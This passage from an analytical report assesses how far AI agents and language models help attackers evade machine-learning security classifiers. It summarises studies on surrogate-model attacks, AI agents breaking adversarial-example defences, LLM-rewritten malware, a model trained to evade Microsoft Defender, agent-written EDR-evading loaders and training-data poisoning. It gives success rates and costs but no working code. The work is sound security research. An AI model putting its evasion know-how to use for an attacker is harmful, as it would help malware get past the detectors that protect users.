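Other people can package some of this work too. SecML Malware includes ways to change Windows programs without breaking them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* used an existing free tool to find the parts of a file that can safely change, and preserved the function of files in all seven formats tested. The researchers still thought the job required a thorough understanding of each format. They also assumed that writing malware and fooling classifiers usually require different expertise, so a criminal who is good at one may need help with the other.

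### A target, or a good stand-in

*REPLICANT* (2026) explains that attackers usually have limited access to the model they want to fool, so they often use a surrogate, or substitute, model instead.

Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of each attachment and send it to the right malware scanner. Magika doesn't detect malware itself, but malware sent to the wrong scanner is more likely to get through. Google had published the model with the same weights Gmail was using, so any attacker had free white-box access. In the Google study, researchers could fool Magika about 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes of a file.

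The researchers then attacked a version of Magika that differed from their own copy only in the randomness of its training. The attack succeeded 35% of the time when they changed ten bytes, and building it on several copies raised the rate. Even the 35% rate was for a well-supplied attacker, since the researchers knew Magika's design and training method and had collected 20 million files to train their copies on. Google has since deployed a stronger defence. An attacker with large resources now has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

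Fooling Magika is also only part of getting malware through Gmail. The researchers delivered one malicious PDF to their own account, but they had picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed. It also arrived without a file extension, so some computers might have failed to open it.

More optimization can make an attack transfer less well. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) built attacks on a stand-in model and tried them on a laboratory malware detector made of many decision trees. An attack that took one step along the gradient succeeded 52.9% of the time, compared with 45.2% for one that took many steps. The longer search probably exploited quirks of the stand-in that the detector didn't share. A beginner who picks the most powerful algorithm in a toolkit might therefore do worse than one who picks the simplest.

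The best evidence on real products comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained a stand-in model for each of 11 antivirus products, including Windows Defender and Kaspersky's. The stand-ins matched 97% of the products' verdicts, but two published attack methods guided by them got only 9% and 21% of malicious files past the real products. A third method, which the researchers had tailored to the way these products detect malware, got 84% past. Matching verdicts are evidently a poor guide to whether an attack will transfer, because a stand-in can reach the same verdict as a product by relying on different parts of the file, and changing those parts won't change the product's verdict.

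Anyone can get these products and run them at home, and the researchers met no limits on queries. Collecting the training data took an average of 67 queries and two seconds for each malicious file. For the roughly 120,000 malicious files in the dataset, this comes to about eight million queries and less than three days per product, if the averages apply to each product separately. Over seven months, the agreement between the stand-ins and the seven products that the researchers could follow fell by only 1.6 percentage points.

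The 84% figure has two limitations. The tests covered only the scanning of files at rest, whereas many products also monitor programs as they run. Most of the detections also depended on a few short patterns in the file, much like traditional antivirus signatures, so the experiment only partly tested attacks on machine learning.

### Learning from a blocked attempt

An attacker who sees only a model's verdicts can need many queries. Debenedetti and colleagues tested different methods on an image classifier and found medians ranging from 328 to 9,731 queries. The first attack of this kind needed more than 100,000. Even the method that used the fewest queries was conspicuous, with 244 of its 328 flagged.

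Debenedetti and colleagues explain the trade-off between flagged and unflagged queries with a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which you can drop an egg without breaking it. Suppose an attacker has one image that passes and one that the system flags, and wants to find the point between them where the verdict changes, to within one part in a thousand. Halving the interval each time takes about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. Moving in small, equal steps from the image that passes takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. An attacker who can accept two flagged queries can take big steps until the first flag, then small steps from the last point that passed, using at most about $2\sqrt{1000} \approx 63$ queries.

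An attack repeats this kind of search many times, so the flagged queries add up. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the researchers' stealthy attack needed 79 flagged queries to reach a given level of visible distortion on a single typical image, compared with 172 for the original version. Eykholt and colleagues point out that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender. With malware, this reduction may not be possible at all, because it is hard to find working programs partway between a harmless one and a malicious one.

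Some recent attacks need very little feedback. *DroidBreaker* (2026) used at most ten VirusTotal queries for each malicious Android app and reduced the number of engines that flagged the app by an average of 29%. Two well-known engines missed most of the altered apps, but on average, most of the engines that had flagged the original still flagged the new version. VirusTotal's feedback is also unusually informative, because the number of engines that flag an app works rather like a score, and a bank's fraud filter gives outsiders no such score.

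### Was skill ever the obstacle?

One reading of this history is that skill was never the main obstacle. The algorithms have been free since 2016, and by July 2022 people could run some of them against Windows malware detectors without writing code. Phishers that month were using a simpler trick, blurring logos. Even the skilled contestants mostly did best with simple changes. If this reading is right, an AI that supplies more skill will make little difference, because attackers will still lack access or have easier options.

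The other reading is that the toolkits left attackers too much work. A Metasploit module contains a working attack on a particular piece of software, so the user mostly has to choose the right one. The evasion toolkits contain general methods, which somebody has to adapt to a particular detector and file type. Defenders had much the same complaint. Anderson said in February 2021 that the tools and techniques from academic research often didn't translate to what businesses needed. In the formula for an attack's return, a toolkit reduced only the part of the fixed cost $F$ that pays for the algorithm. Paid evasion services and language models that rewrite code might reduce more of $F$.

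For antivirus products, the experiment by Yang and colleagues favours this second reading. All three methods had the same access to the same stand-ins, but their success rates ranged from 9% to 84%. The tailored method added an understanding of how the products worked, which no toolkit supplied. The experiment did not compare experts with beginners, because researchers ran all three methods, and they had an interest in their own doing best. Still, access seems unlikely to have been the main obstacle, since anybody could get the products and query them millions of times.

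The first reading is more convincing for online services such as Facebook, because an attacker can't run a private copy of the service's spam defences, and knowing more about machine learning doesn't help recover a closed account.

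## AI agents that break published defences

Attackers using toolkits still had to adapt a general method to a particular target. Researchers do the same work when they design attacks to get round one another's published defences, such as methods for making image classifiers resist optimized attacks. Whether a new attack works is easy to check, so this task is a good way to measure how much of an expert's job AI can do.

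In 2020, a group of leading experts including Tramèr and Carlini broke thirteen recently published defences by hand, as reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the group's "key message" was that nobody can automate tailored attacks like these. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that automated part of the work. It found clearly stronger attacks than the best standard tool on 10 of 24 defences, and did about as well or better on the rest. Its developers still considered inventing truly new attacks too creative to automate fully.

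### GPT-4 and AI-Guardian

Researchers first used language models in this work to write code. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) had GPT-4 write all the code for an attack on AI-Guardian, a defence presented that year at a leading security conference. The attack cut AI-Guardian's robustness, the share of attacked images that it still classified correctly, from a claimed 98% to 8%.

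The ideas came from Carlini, who had been breaking such defences for years. Some of them were bad, and GPT-4 implemented those too, producing code that ran but achieved nothing. Carlini fixed simple bugs by hand and was certain he could have written the whole attack faster himself.

He had also chosen a target that looked obviously insecure to him. AI-Guardian's developers had reported that even an attacker who could replace the middle 90% of a picture would succeed less than 15% of the time, a claim an expert would find hard to believe. GPT-4 played no part in that judgement, and it didn't ask for clarification when an instruction was unclear to it. A beginner using GPT-4 in 2023 could have produced code very quickly but wouldn't have known what to ask for.

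### The 75 defences

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, assembled 75 defended image classifiers to test whether a model could do the job without such directions. Fifty-one are real implementations, which researchers released with their papers or other people wrote from those papers. The other 24 are teaching versions of published defences from a Google self-study course, with code that is as simple and readable as possible.

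To find 51 working defences, the researchers started from more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that described suitably varied defences and came with public code. They could get the code from only 46 of these papers to run. Most of the rest still failed after a few hours of effort, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. The benchmark therefore excludes code that even experts could not get running.

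For each defence, an agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working program that runs the defended classifier, 1,000 images, and a limit on how far it may change each image. In colour images, each pixel's colour values may change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The agent must return 1,000 altered images within the limit, with no restriction on attempts or computing time.

An attack counts as a break if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to below half of what it was on the original images. For example, a classifier that gets 90% of the originals right has to fall below 45%.

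Some of the 51 defences may be impossible to break by this standard, so even a perfect attacker might not score 100% on this benchmark. The list includes several forms of adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacked images. Carlini's 2023 paper treats this approach as an exception to the rule that defences are soon broken. Agents reduced the accuracy of TRADES, a well-known version, from 85% to 57%, which is well short of a break.

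### Where the attempts failed

The researchers built an agent that worked through four stages, copying how a human expert would proceed. The best model on the real defences in March 2025 was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its progress was as follows:

| Stage | Defences that passed, out of 51 | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Run the whole defence as one program that takes an image and returns probabilities | 31 | 20 |
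| Make it possible to calculate a gradient through that program | 22 | 9 |
| Take one step along the gradient, to check that it leads anywhere useful | 13 | 9 |
| Repeat the step many times to get the finished attack | 11 | 2 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, which is mostly software engineering. Many defences process the image in complicated ways before classifying it, and the agent couldn't convert that code into the form it needed. Some defences also behave randomly, and for a few of these the agent had a correct version but didn't recognise it because two runs gave slightly different outputs.

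Carlini and colleagues say that human experts often have the most trouble with the second stage. The agent usually failed there because the defence contained a step with no gradient and the agent couldn't find a substitute that worked. In one case it wrote a custom gradient that added up the image's pixels, which let the program run but gave no information about how to fool the classifier. At the last stage, when a gradient pointed in a misleading direction, the agent never worked out how to correct it.

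Better coding ability would probably fix the early failures. The later ones seem to require what Carlini supplied in 2023, a sense of when a result is too odd to trust.

No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the outdated first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 11 successes all came from the other 35 defences, of which it broke 31%.

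The agents did much better on the teaching versions than on real defences, but their results on the teaching versions were a poor guide to how they would do on the real ones. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching versions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke more of the real defences. The paper gives inconsistent counts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on real defences, ranging from 6 to 9. Models that reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's o1, generally did worse than the others, perhaps because they needed a differently designed agent.

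Attempts cost between $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 for o1. Including failed attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 or $4 for each real defence it broke, and o1 cost about $64 for each of the three it broke. These figures cover charges for using the models but not the researchers' time. Carlini's 2023 paper estimated that a human expert usually needs a few hours per defence, which would cost more than either model's cost per success, though an expert would expect to succeed far more often.

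### Scores since March 2025

The best published scores come from the version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) presented at a machine-learning conference in July 2025. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the teaching versions, while an ensemble of agents broke 37% and 87% respectively. In the March version, all the agents together had broken 14 of the 51 real defences, or 27%.

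There seem to be no published scores for later models. The researchers' public collection of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By December 2026 the 37% figure was 17 months old, and it is probably far below what current agents could score.

Related work supports that guess. In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved on more than 30 published attack algorithms, but did much worse when they started without a library of those earlier methods. Agents have also become good at exploiting ordinary software flaws. *ExploitGym* (May 2026) gave them two hours per task to turn a known flaw into a working attack. With standard protections switched off, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. Switching the protections on cut the success rates substantially, but not to zero. Exploiting software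 flaws is a different problem from fooling a classifier, but both involve understanding somebody else's messy code, which is where the agent in AutoAdvExBench most often got stuck.

A new score on the same 75 defences would be hard to interpret, because other researchers had already published attacks on some of them, and a model's training data might include those attacks. Carlini and colleagues weren't very worried about this in March 2025. Giving their agent the paper that described how to break a defence hardly improved its success rate, so partial recall of the paper was unlikely to have helped. But a stronger model could make much better use of the same information, and the logs of the benchmark's successful attacks are now also public.

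### What carries over to security products

Security products rarely come with source code, and few vendors publish their models as Google did with Magika, so an attacker usually has to work without the model's internals. Someone who has bought an antivirus program already has a running copy and can largely skip the stage at which the agent failed most often. But they can't do the next stage, calculating a gradient through the product. They need a substitute model or a search that uses only the product's responses, and substitutes can work poorly, as Yang and colleagues found with antivirus products.

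White-box access may matter less than it seems, since Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that searches without gradients can break many of the defences in their benchmark. Dawson, Mulla and colleagues ran the nearest test of agents without such access in *AIRTBench* (June 2025). They gave agents 70 puzzles about attacking AI systems, taken from a website run by their employer, the security company Dreadnode. The agents got a description of the goal and some starter code but could not see the system's internals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43 of the puzzles at least once in ten tries. It succeeded in 47.5% of its attempts to evade image classifiers and 50% of those to evade classifiers of other data, but in none of its attempts on audio.

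These results are surprisingly good for a model that broke only about a fifth of the real defences with full access. Part of the explanation is surely that somebody designed each puzzle for people to solve. The puzzles resemble the teaching versions in AutoAdvExBench more than the real defences. The success rate was 14% on the puzzles that Dreadnode rated hard, and only 12 of the 70 puzzles involved evasion.

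Dawson and colleagues also report that agents solved hard puzzles more than 5,000 times as fast as people did. The agents were certainly faster, but the multiple means little because the human times seem to measure elapsed time rather than time spent working. The best agents took about a minute on one puzzle, while people took an average of 42 hours even though 82% of them solved it.

The kind of feedback an agent gets probably matters more than whether it can see inside the model. Researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, say white-box attacks suit automation because earlier methods provide strong starting points and the agent gets frequent, detailed numbers showing whether it is making progress. An agent attacking a security product that returns only a verdict gets no such numbers.

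The images in AutoAdvExBench are also easier to work with than malware, because the agent never has to check whether an altered image still works. An agent that attacks malware detectors has to fool the detector and also test that the altered malware still functions.

Unlimited attempts help the agent most, and they are realistic mainly when the attacker can run the product privately. The computing bill can still grow, because most of it goes on failed attempts. In AIRTBench, a successful attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 15,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write, which companies charge for), while a failed one used about 87,000. Because the model failed slightly more than half the time, failures used nearly nine-tenths of the tokens. An attacker could save some of these tokens by giving up early.

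Two other differences make the benchmark *harder* than a criminal's task. Its real defences were built specifically to resist optimized attacks, and many commercial classifiers may have no such protection. The standard for a break is also stricter than a criminal would need. The attack on TRADES didn't count as a break, yet it fooled the classifier on about a third of the images it had previously classified correctly. Getting a third of his malware past a detector would be a very good result for a criminal, provided that the files still worked and the vendor was slow to respond.

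### Who writes the plan

No human directed the agent during its attacks in AutoAdvExBench, but people had given it the four stages. Without those stages, models did badly. When asked only to write an attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 broke no defences, even with eight tries at each. With 30 rounds to run their code and fix errors, they broke three between them. Coding agents designed for general software work didn't do significantly better, because their designers hadn't prepared them for the kinds of errors that came up.

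So in early 2025 a good part of the expertise was in the plan. Following an existing plan can be very cheap. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) gave agents a medical prediction model, patient data and a written specification of four standard security tests, including two evasion attacks. The specification outlined each algorithm step by step, and the agents had to write and run all the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all 18 of its runs for $12 (67 cents a run), and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of its runs for $8 (44 cents a run). Neither was the strongest model available when the study appeared in July 2026.

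The older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18 runs. Its seven failures involved stopping before saving a result, getting the final arithmetic wrong, and submitting an empty file. A beginner with no knowledge of machine learning could have spotted at least the unsaved result and the empty file.

Eniolade tested whether agents could follow instructions, and scored them on how closely their results matched a reference solution. The targets were small models of patient records, much simpler than the defences in AutoAdvExBench, and the agents didn't have to decide which attack to try. The results still differ markedly from those of March 2025, when an agent could be given the published attack and do hardly any better than without it.

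AI agents do the programming, and increasingly the debugging, that used to make attack research slow, but they have not been shown to remove the need for skill. Somebody still has to choose a promising target and work out the stages of an attack on it, and no published experiment has tested whether a beginner with a current agent can do that. This matters less for attackers who can get a plan from someone else, and one competent person could write a plan for a widely used product that many attackers could follow. Carlini and colleagues have released the code for their benchmark, and a criminal group with its own expert could sell a plan for attacking an antivirus product to customers who have no expert. The buyers would need an agent, a copy of the product, and a new plan whenever the vendor changed the product enough to make the old one fail.

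## Language models that rewrite malicious code to pass detectors

Making a malicious program look different is a programming task, and language models are good at programming. Researchers have tested them against malware and phishing detectors, including commercial products, and report success rates from 8% to 97%. Most of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers attacked and what they counted as success, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

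### Rewriting existing malware

In December 2024, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported one of these experiments in *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*. A language model rewrote malicious JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, one step at a time. At each step, the researchers' program tried several rewrites and kept the one that lowered a detector's score the most. On a few hundred scripts, this optimized attack changed the detector's verdict from malicious to harmless 88% of the time.

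The detector was Unit 42's own, so the researchers could see its exact score as often as they liked, which few phishers could do. They also checked whether the results carried over to other companies' detectors. In one example, 13 engines on VirusTotal flagged the original script and none flagged the rewritten one, even four days later. Unit 42 says detections fell significantly for its other scripts too, but gives no average.

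The account gives no cost or hours of work. Much of the expertise probably went into a tool, also Unit 42's own, that discarded any rewritten script whose behaviour differed from the original's. An attacker needs some check of this kind, as Kaspersky's team discovered in the 2021 malware contest.

Criminals could already scramble JavaScript without a language model, and one free tool for doing so has more than 180,000 downloads a week. But defenders have learned to recognise the predictable changes that tool makes. Unit 42 found that a language model's versions looked much more like ordinary code, so language models improve phishers' existing ability to disguise their code.

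*LLMalMorph* (2025) tested rewriting without any search, meaning that detector responses did not guide the changes. The researchers used a free language model, running on a single graphics card, to quickly produce 618 variants of ten Windows malware programs whose source code was public.

The guesses helped a little. On VirusTotal, 73% of the variants triggered fewer engines than the original did. For the simplest program, the average share of engines that flagged it fell from 72% to 41%. For four others, it fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, and at least half of the engines still flagged the average variant.

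*LLMalMorph* also reports success rates of up to 91% against a machine-learning classifier, but that figure is the best of 24 results and covers variants of a single ransomware program. The researchers tried three classifiers at a strict setting that allowed very few false alarms. Two of them flagged none of the ten original programs, so there was nothing to evade, and the third flagged only four. The researchers had rewritten each of those four in six ways, and in 15 of the 24 combinations, no variant got past the classifier.

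Many variants also stopped working properly. Among those that fewer VirusTotal engines flagged, the share that still did what the original did ranged from 20% to 86%, depending on the program. One of the researchers, an expert in evasive malware, spent 13.67 hours fixing code that wouldn't compile, an average of about 80 seconds per variant. *LLMalMorph* argues that an attacker would need only ordinary knowledge of C++ and Windows to make these fixes. That seems right, and a current coding agent could probably make most of them. But the researcher only got the variants to compile, and making the broken ones work again would have taken more time.

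### Attacks that improve with practice

An attacker who can learn from earlier attacks puts in more effort at the start but less for each new file. Reinforcement learning is appealing for this reason, and gym-malware was already using it in 2018.

Learned attacks have done much better against research classifiers than against commercial antivirus. According to *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), MAB-Malware evaded research classifiers 74% to 97% of the time and commercial antivirus 32% to 48% of the time. Files that evaded one research classifier usually evaded another, but at most 7% of attacks carried over between pure machine-learning models and commercial antivirus.

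In *Adversarial Agents*, Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker improves with practice. During training, its success rate rose by up to 13.2% and the number of queries it needed fell by up to 16.9%. On new inputs, the trained attacker then beat standard attacks, with up to 17% more successes and 31% fewer queries. The gains were useful but modest, and they came from attacking image classifiers that returned full scores, a task that doesn't require keeping a program working.

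*REPLICANT* applied the idea to Android malware in August 2026, under harder conditions. Its attacker practised on a stand-in model and then attacked a target that returned only verdicts. Across seven research detectors and many choices of stand-in, it evaded detection 78.8% of the time within 20 queries. Altered apps that had already evaded the stand-in evaded the target only 43.3% of the time when submitted without further changes.

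The practice mattered less than these figures suggest. *REPLICANT* also tested an attacker that picked changes at random from the same list, which succeeded 59.4% of the time. Practice therefore added about 19 percentage points, and most of the success came from the list. It contained thousands of changes that earlier researchers had prepared so that the malware would keep working. Toolkits often left this part of an attack to the user, and here too experts supplied it. The researchers calculated how each change would look to the detectors, which is much easier than rebuilding and running every app.

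General-purpose language models can also choose which changes to make. In *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors*, Lan and Nait-Abdesselam (2025) used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to attack three research detectors and succeeded up to 97% of the time. They needed about three attempts per sample, which they made against a second language model that stood in for the target. They knew which features the detectors measured, but not the detectors' models or training data.

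The attacks, however, changed only the list of an app's features, not the app itself. The rules allowed only additions, on the reasoning that adding a feature shouldn't break anything, but nobody had to build an app with the added features. The better of two older methods, given the same knowledge, already succeeded 91% to 93% of the time, so language models improved the result by four to six percentage points at best, on the easier half of the problem.

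### Dante-7B and Microsoft Defender

In August 2025 Outflank, a company that sells evasion tools to professional security testers, published *Training Specialist Models*. It explains how Kyle Avery, a researcher at the company, trained a small language model called Dante-7B to get past Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a major commercial endpoint detection product that watches a computer's files and behaviour and raises alerts. The model writes loaders, which are short programs that start another piece of malicious code.

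Dante-7B was trained by trial and error against running copies of Microsoft Defender. After training, just over 8% of its outputs raised no alert. General-purpose models did worse, including DeepSeek R1, which is about 100 times as large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly as good as Dante-7B at writing code that compiled, but fell well behind on the later steps.

Avery's slides for *Training Specialist Models* put the computing cost at $1,350. Windows Central, citing his interview with the news site Dark Reading, reported $1,500 to $1,600 and about three months of development. The labour surely cost more. Three months of full-time work at $50 an hour would come to about $26,000, nearly 20 times the slides' figure for computing. Once he had trained the model, each new loader cost a fraction of a cent.

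### What eight attempts are worth

At that price an attacker can afford a lot of failures. If every attempt had an 8% chance of passing, whatever happened to the others, the chance that at least one of eight would pass is

$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^8 = 1 - 0.92^8 \approx 0.49$$

or about 49%. By the same reasoning, 36 attempts would give a 95% chance. Outflank says that generating eight outputs per prompt improved performance "substantially".

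But attempts by one model at one task aren't independent. Suppose the model succeeds 80% of the time on one task in ten and never succeeds on the other nine. Its average success rate is still 8%, but with eight attempts at a randomly chosen task, the chance of at least one pass is about 10%. More attempts would hardly help, because the model would mostly be retrying tasks it never passes. Dante-7B's real figure is presumably between 10% and 49%.

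A newer experiment shows that the assumption of independence can fail badly. In *BypassGym*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write loaders and ran them on computers protected by six endpoint products. The agent using DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash got past the product on the first try in 14 of 18 cases. If the tries were independent, two would succeed about 95% of the time, and ten almost always. But when the agent had up to ten tries and learned only whether each had passed, it again succeeded in 14 of 18 cases. The agent using GLM-5.3 Flash had the same two results.

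Eighteen cases are too few to rule out a small benefit from retrying, but they are enough to rule out a benefit close to what we would expect if the attempts were independent. Some combinations were hard. For example, all five models in the experiment failed to get one remote-control program past Bitdefender's security product.

An attacker also has to find out which attempt passed. If someone runs eight of Dante-7B's loaders on a victim's computer, the first has a 92% chance of failing or raising an alert. Alerts go to the victim's security staff, who may disconnect the computer before the intruder reaches a loader that works. Even if a loader runs, the intruder can't be sure that it didn't raise an alert.

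So the 49% figure is relevant only to an attacker who can test privately, which requires obtaining the product. At an 8% success rate, that attacker would need an average of 12 or 13 tests to find one silent loader. Outflank says a test can take several minutes because each one needs a fresh virtual machine, so finding a loader would take about an hour, or less if several tests run at once. That is little time for an attacker who can reuse the loader on many victims.

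### How much the attacker has to know

Outflank concluded from Dante-7B that anyone could train a model to get past security products "without knowing how to evade the product themselves". This claim is partly supported. Avery wrote none of the example loaders in the training data and removed the few that already evaded Defender, so the model must have learned to evade it by trial and error.

Avery, however, had a background in simulated attacks and worked for a company that makes evasion tools. He built a system that ran each loader on a new Windows machine with Defender installed and turned the resulting alerts into a score. A separate machine without security software checked that the loader worked, since otherwise the model could have scored well by writing harmless programs. The tasks he gave the model also named particular evasion methods, so someone who knew nothing about evasion would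 have struggled to write them.

Outflank's claim is therefore true only in a narrow sense. Avery didn't need to know Defender's weaknesses, but he did need machine-learning skills, a reliable test system and some general knowledge of evasion. Ordinary attackers are unlikely to have all of these. They can avoid most of the work by downloading Dante-7B, which Outflank has released for free, but it was trained against Defender as it was in 2025.

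Yuan and colleagues tested the claim better, because they ran the same agents with and without expert knowledge. In September 2026, they tried five cheap models against six detection products, using three freely available remote-control programs as the malicious code. The agents succeeded in 71 of 90 runs. Without an AI-written loader, the same programs evaded detection in only 3 of 18 cases.

| Product | Passed without an AI-written loader, out of 3 | Passed with one, out of 15 | Still passed one to four weeks later |
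|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Defender Antivirus | 0 | 15 | 14 |
| Trend Micro | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Kaspersky | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Elastic | 0 | 13 | 10 |
| Sophos | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Bitdefender | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The 8% and 79% results, a year apart, aren't directly comparable because the tests defined success differently. Outflank required that the product raise no alerts. Yuan and colleagues ignored alerts and passed a loader if it survived for about 80 seconds and they could then run a command and transfer a file. They argue that a real attacker may not care about alerts, which is reasonable for a quick theft but much less so for an intruder who needs to stay for days. The tests also used different products, since the Defender in the table is the antivirus program that comes with Windows and Outflank attacked the business product.

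In the main experiment, the agents had a collection of 37 published evasion methods and several finished projects. Without this collection, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash succeeded in 13 of 18 runs instead of 17, and GLM-5.3 Flash in 9 instead of 15. Expert knowledge clearly helped, but the agents still succeeded in 22 of 36 runs without it, using what the models already knew and what they could look up. This result supports Outflank's claim better than Dante-7B did.

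The researchers still supplied the test system, and its detailed feedback helped. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash succeeded in 17 runs when the system reported which checks a loader had failed, and in 14 when it reported only that the loader had failed. A beginner would have to build such a system or get an agent to build one, and *BypassGym* didn't test whether an agent could.

In 58 of the 71 successful runs, the first loader the agent tried got past the product. These were not optimized attacks, because the agent had not yet received a verdict from the product that could guide a search. They are closer to an ordinary malware author writing something new and finding that it works. If a cheap model can do that in 15 minutes, an ordinary attacker has less reason to use optimization.

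DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash's 17 successful runs took an average of 16 minutes and 1.5 million tokens each. Its single failed run lasted nearly three hours and used 48 million tokens, almost twice as many as the successful runs combined.

### Who gains from retraining

Defenders can also generate evasive files, label them as malicious and add them to a detector's training data. Unit 42 did this with 10,000 rewritten versions of phishing scripts from 2021 or earlier, a separate set from the few hundred scripts behind the 88% figure. After retraining, its detector caught 10% more of the real malicious scripts that appeared from 2022 onwards. This is more convincing than most retraining results because the test used later malware from real criminals rather than more output from the same attack. Unit 42 then put a retrained detector into one of its products. It didn't report how retraining affected false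 alarms or how often the rewriting attack still beat the new detector.

Other researchers have measured how much retraining detectors weakens the attack. In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, retraining once made the next attack 33% less effective. Lan and Nait-Abdesselam added 200 altered samples to the training data and cut the success of their attack by more than 30% on all three detectors. On two of them, though, well over half of the attacks would still have worked.

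*REPLICANT* went much further, with 15 rounds of attacking and retraining. Afterwards, an attacker with full access to the detector succeeded only 9.9% of the time, and one using a different published method 16.3%. The retraining also lowered the detectors' ordinary accuracy. Their average score for catching malware without flagging harmless apps fell from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100 in the first month of testing. A drop of that size could harm a company with millions of customers more than the attack would.

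This protection also depended heavily on the defender correctly guessing what the attacker could do. In another test, *REPLICANT* retrained detectors using only half of the changes on its list. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one who could use the whole list succeeded 91.3% of the time, which means nearly all of the protection was lost.

Ordinary updates can also weaken the protection. Vendors have to retrain detectors anyway, because malware changes and a detector that isn't updated soon gets worse. When the researchers updated hardened detectors monthly with normal new data, the success rate of an old attack gradually rose again to about 20%. Including freshly generated attacks in each update kept it below 1%, with almost no loss of accuracy compared with normal updates. But the attacker in this test had stopped learning years earlier, and a real one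 could retrain too.

For commercial products, the main question is how soon a vendor notices the new files. Yuan and colleagues reran their 71 successful loaders one to four weeks later, on machines given a day to download updates, and 62 still got through, including all 11 that had passed Sophos's product. This is only weak evidence against Berlin's bet that Sophos would quickly block attacks used at scale, because the loaders had run on only a few test machines and the vendors had little chance to notice them. The rates probably apply more to an intruder who targets a few victims than to a criminal who sends the same file to thousands.

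Fifty of the 71 loaders also relied on the same basic method, so a vendor that learned to recognise it could have stopped most of them at once. Ordinary attackers would probably have this problem more than experts, because people who use the same public models and published methods tend to get similar results. Microsoft can download Dante-7B too, generate thousands of its loaders and train Defender on them.

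A criminal group with a private model wouldn't give Microsoft that opportunity. If Defender began catching its loaders, the group could retrain the model. With a working test system already in place, this might cost little more than the $1,100 Avery spent on computing for the trial-and-error stage. Microsoft would have to check every update against the legitimate programs its customers use, while the group would need only one loader that worked.

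## Poisoning training data with automated help

AI agents do best at attacks that give them frequent, detailed feedback, and poisoning training data gives them very little. The attacker has to get files into another organisation's collection, wait for that organisation to retrain its model, and then usually guess what effect the files had. By contrast, a criminal with a private copy of an antivirus product can find out within minutes whether a rewritten piece of malware gets past it.

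### From an uploaded file to a changed detector

Suppose a company trains its malware classifier on files from VirusTotal. Anyone can upload a file there, and subscribers can download other people's files along with the antivirus engines' verdicts. A poisoner then has six steps to get through:

| Step | What it depends on | Does automation make it cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| Make the poisoned files | Programming and knowledge of file formats | Yes, a great deal |
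| Get the company to collect them | Which sources and files the company picks | Hardly; uploading was already cheap, and the company makes the choice |
| Get them the label the attacker wants | Often the verdicts of antivirus engines | Yes, because the attacker can test files on the engines |
| Get them past the company's checks | Filters that outsiders can't see | Only a little |
| Wait for retraining | The company's schedule | No |
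| Find out whether it worked | Access to the updated product | Yes, if anyone can buy the product |

The chance of success is roughly

$$p = p_{\text{collected}} \cdot p_{\text{label}} \cdot p_{\text{kept}} \cdot p_{\text{effect}}$$

where the factors are the chances that the company collects the files, that they carry the wanted label, that they survive its checks, and that the retrained model then makes the intended mistake. If each is one in two, the attack works about 6% of the time. An AI agent that made the labelling certain would raise this only to 12.5%. Uploading more files may not help much either, because a company that ignores a source or filters out a pattern loses the whole batch at once.

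An attacker who owns the product can test it after every update. But if the company retrains once a month, the attacker gets only twelve results a year, and a failure could have come from any earlier step. An agent can also practice on a detector it has trained itself, as researchers do, but this leaves out the steps the company controls.

### Who decides the labels

In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) altered real malware with the evasion toolkit SecML Malware and added the altered files to a detector's retraining data. When the files were labeled harmless, a poisoning rate of 2.85% cut the share of malware the detector caught from 94.7% to 86.0%. When they were labeled correctly, the detector's performance stayed stable.

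Even the drop to 86% is less serious than it looks. The poisoned detector also raised fewer false alarms (on 0.9% of harmless files, down from 3.2%), and its overall ability to tell malware from harmless software hardly changed. The poison seems mainly to have raised the score at which the detector blocks a file, and a company that noticed could lower that score again.

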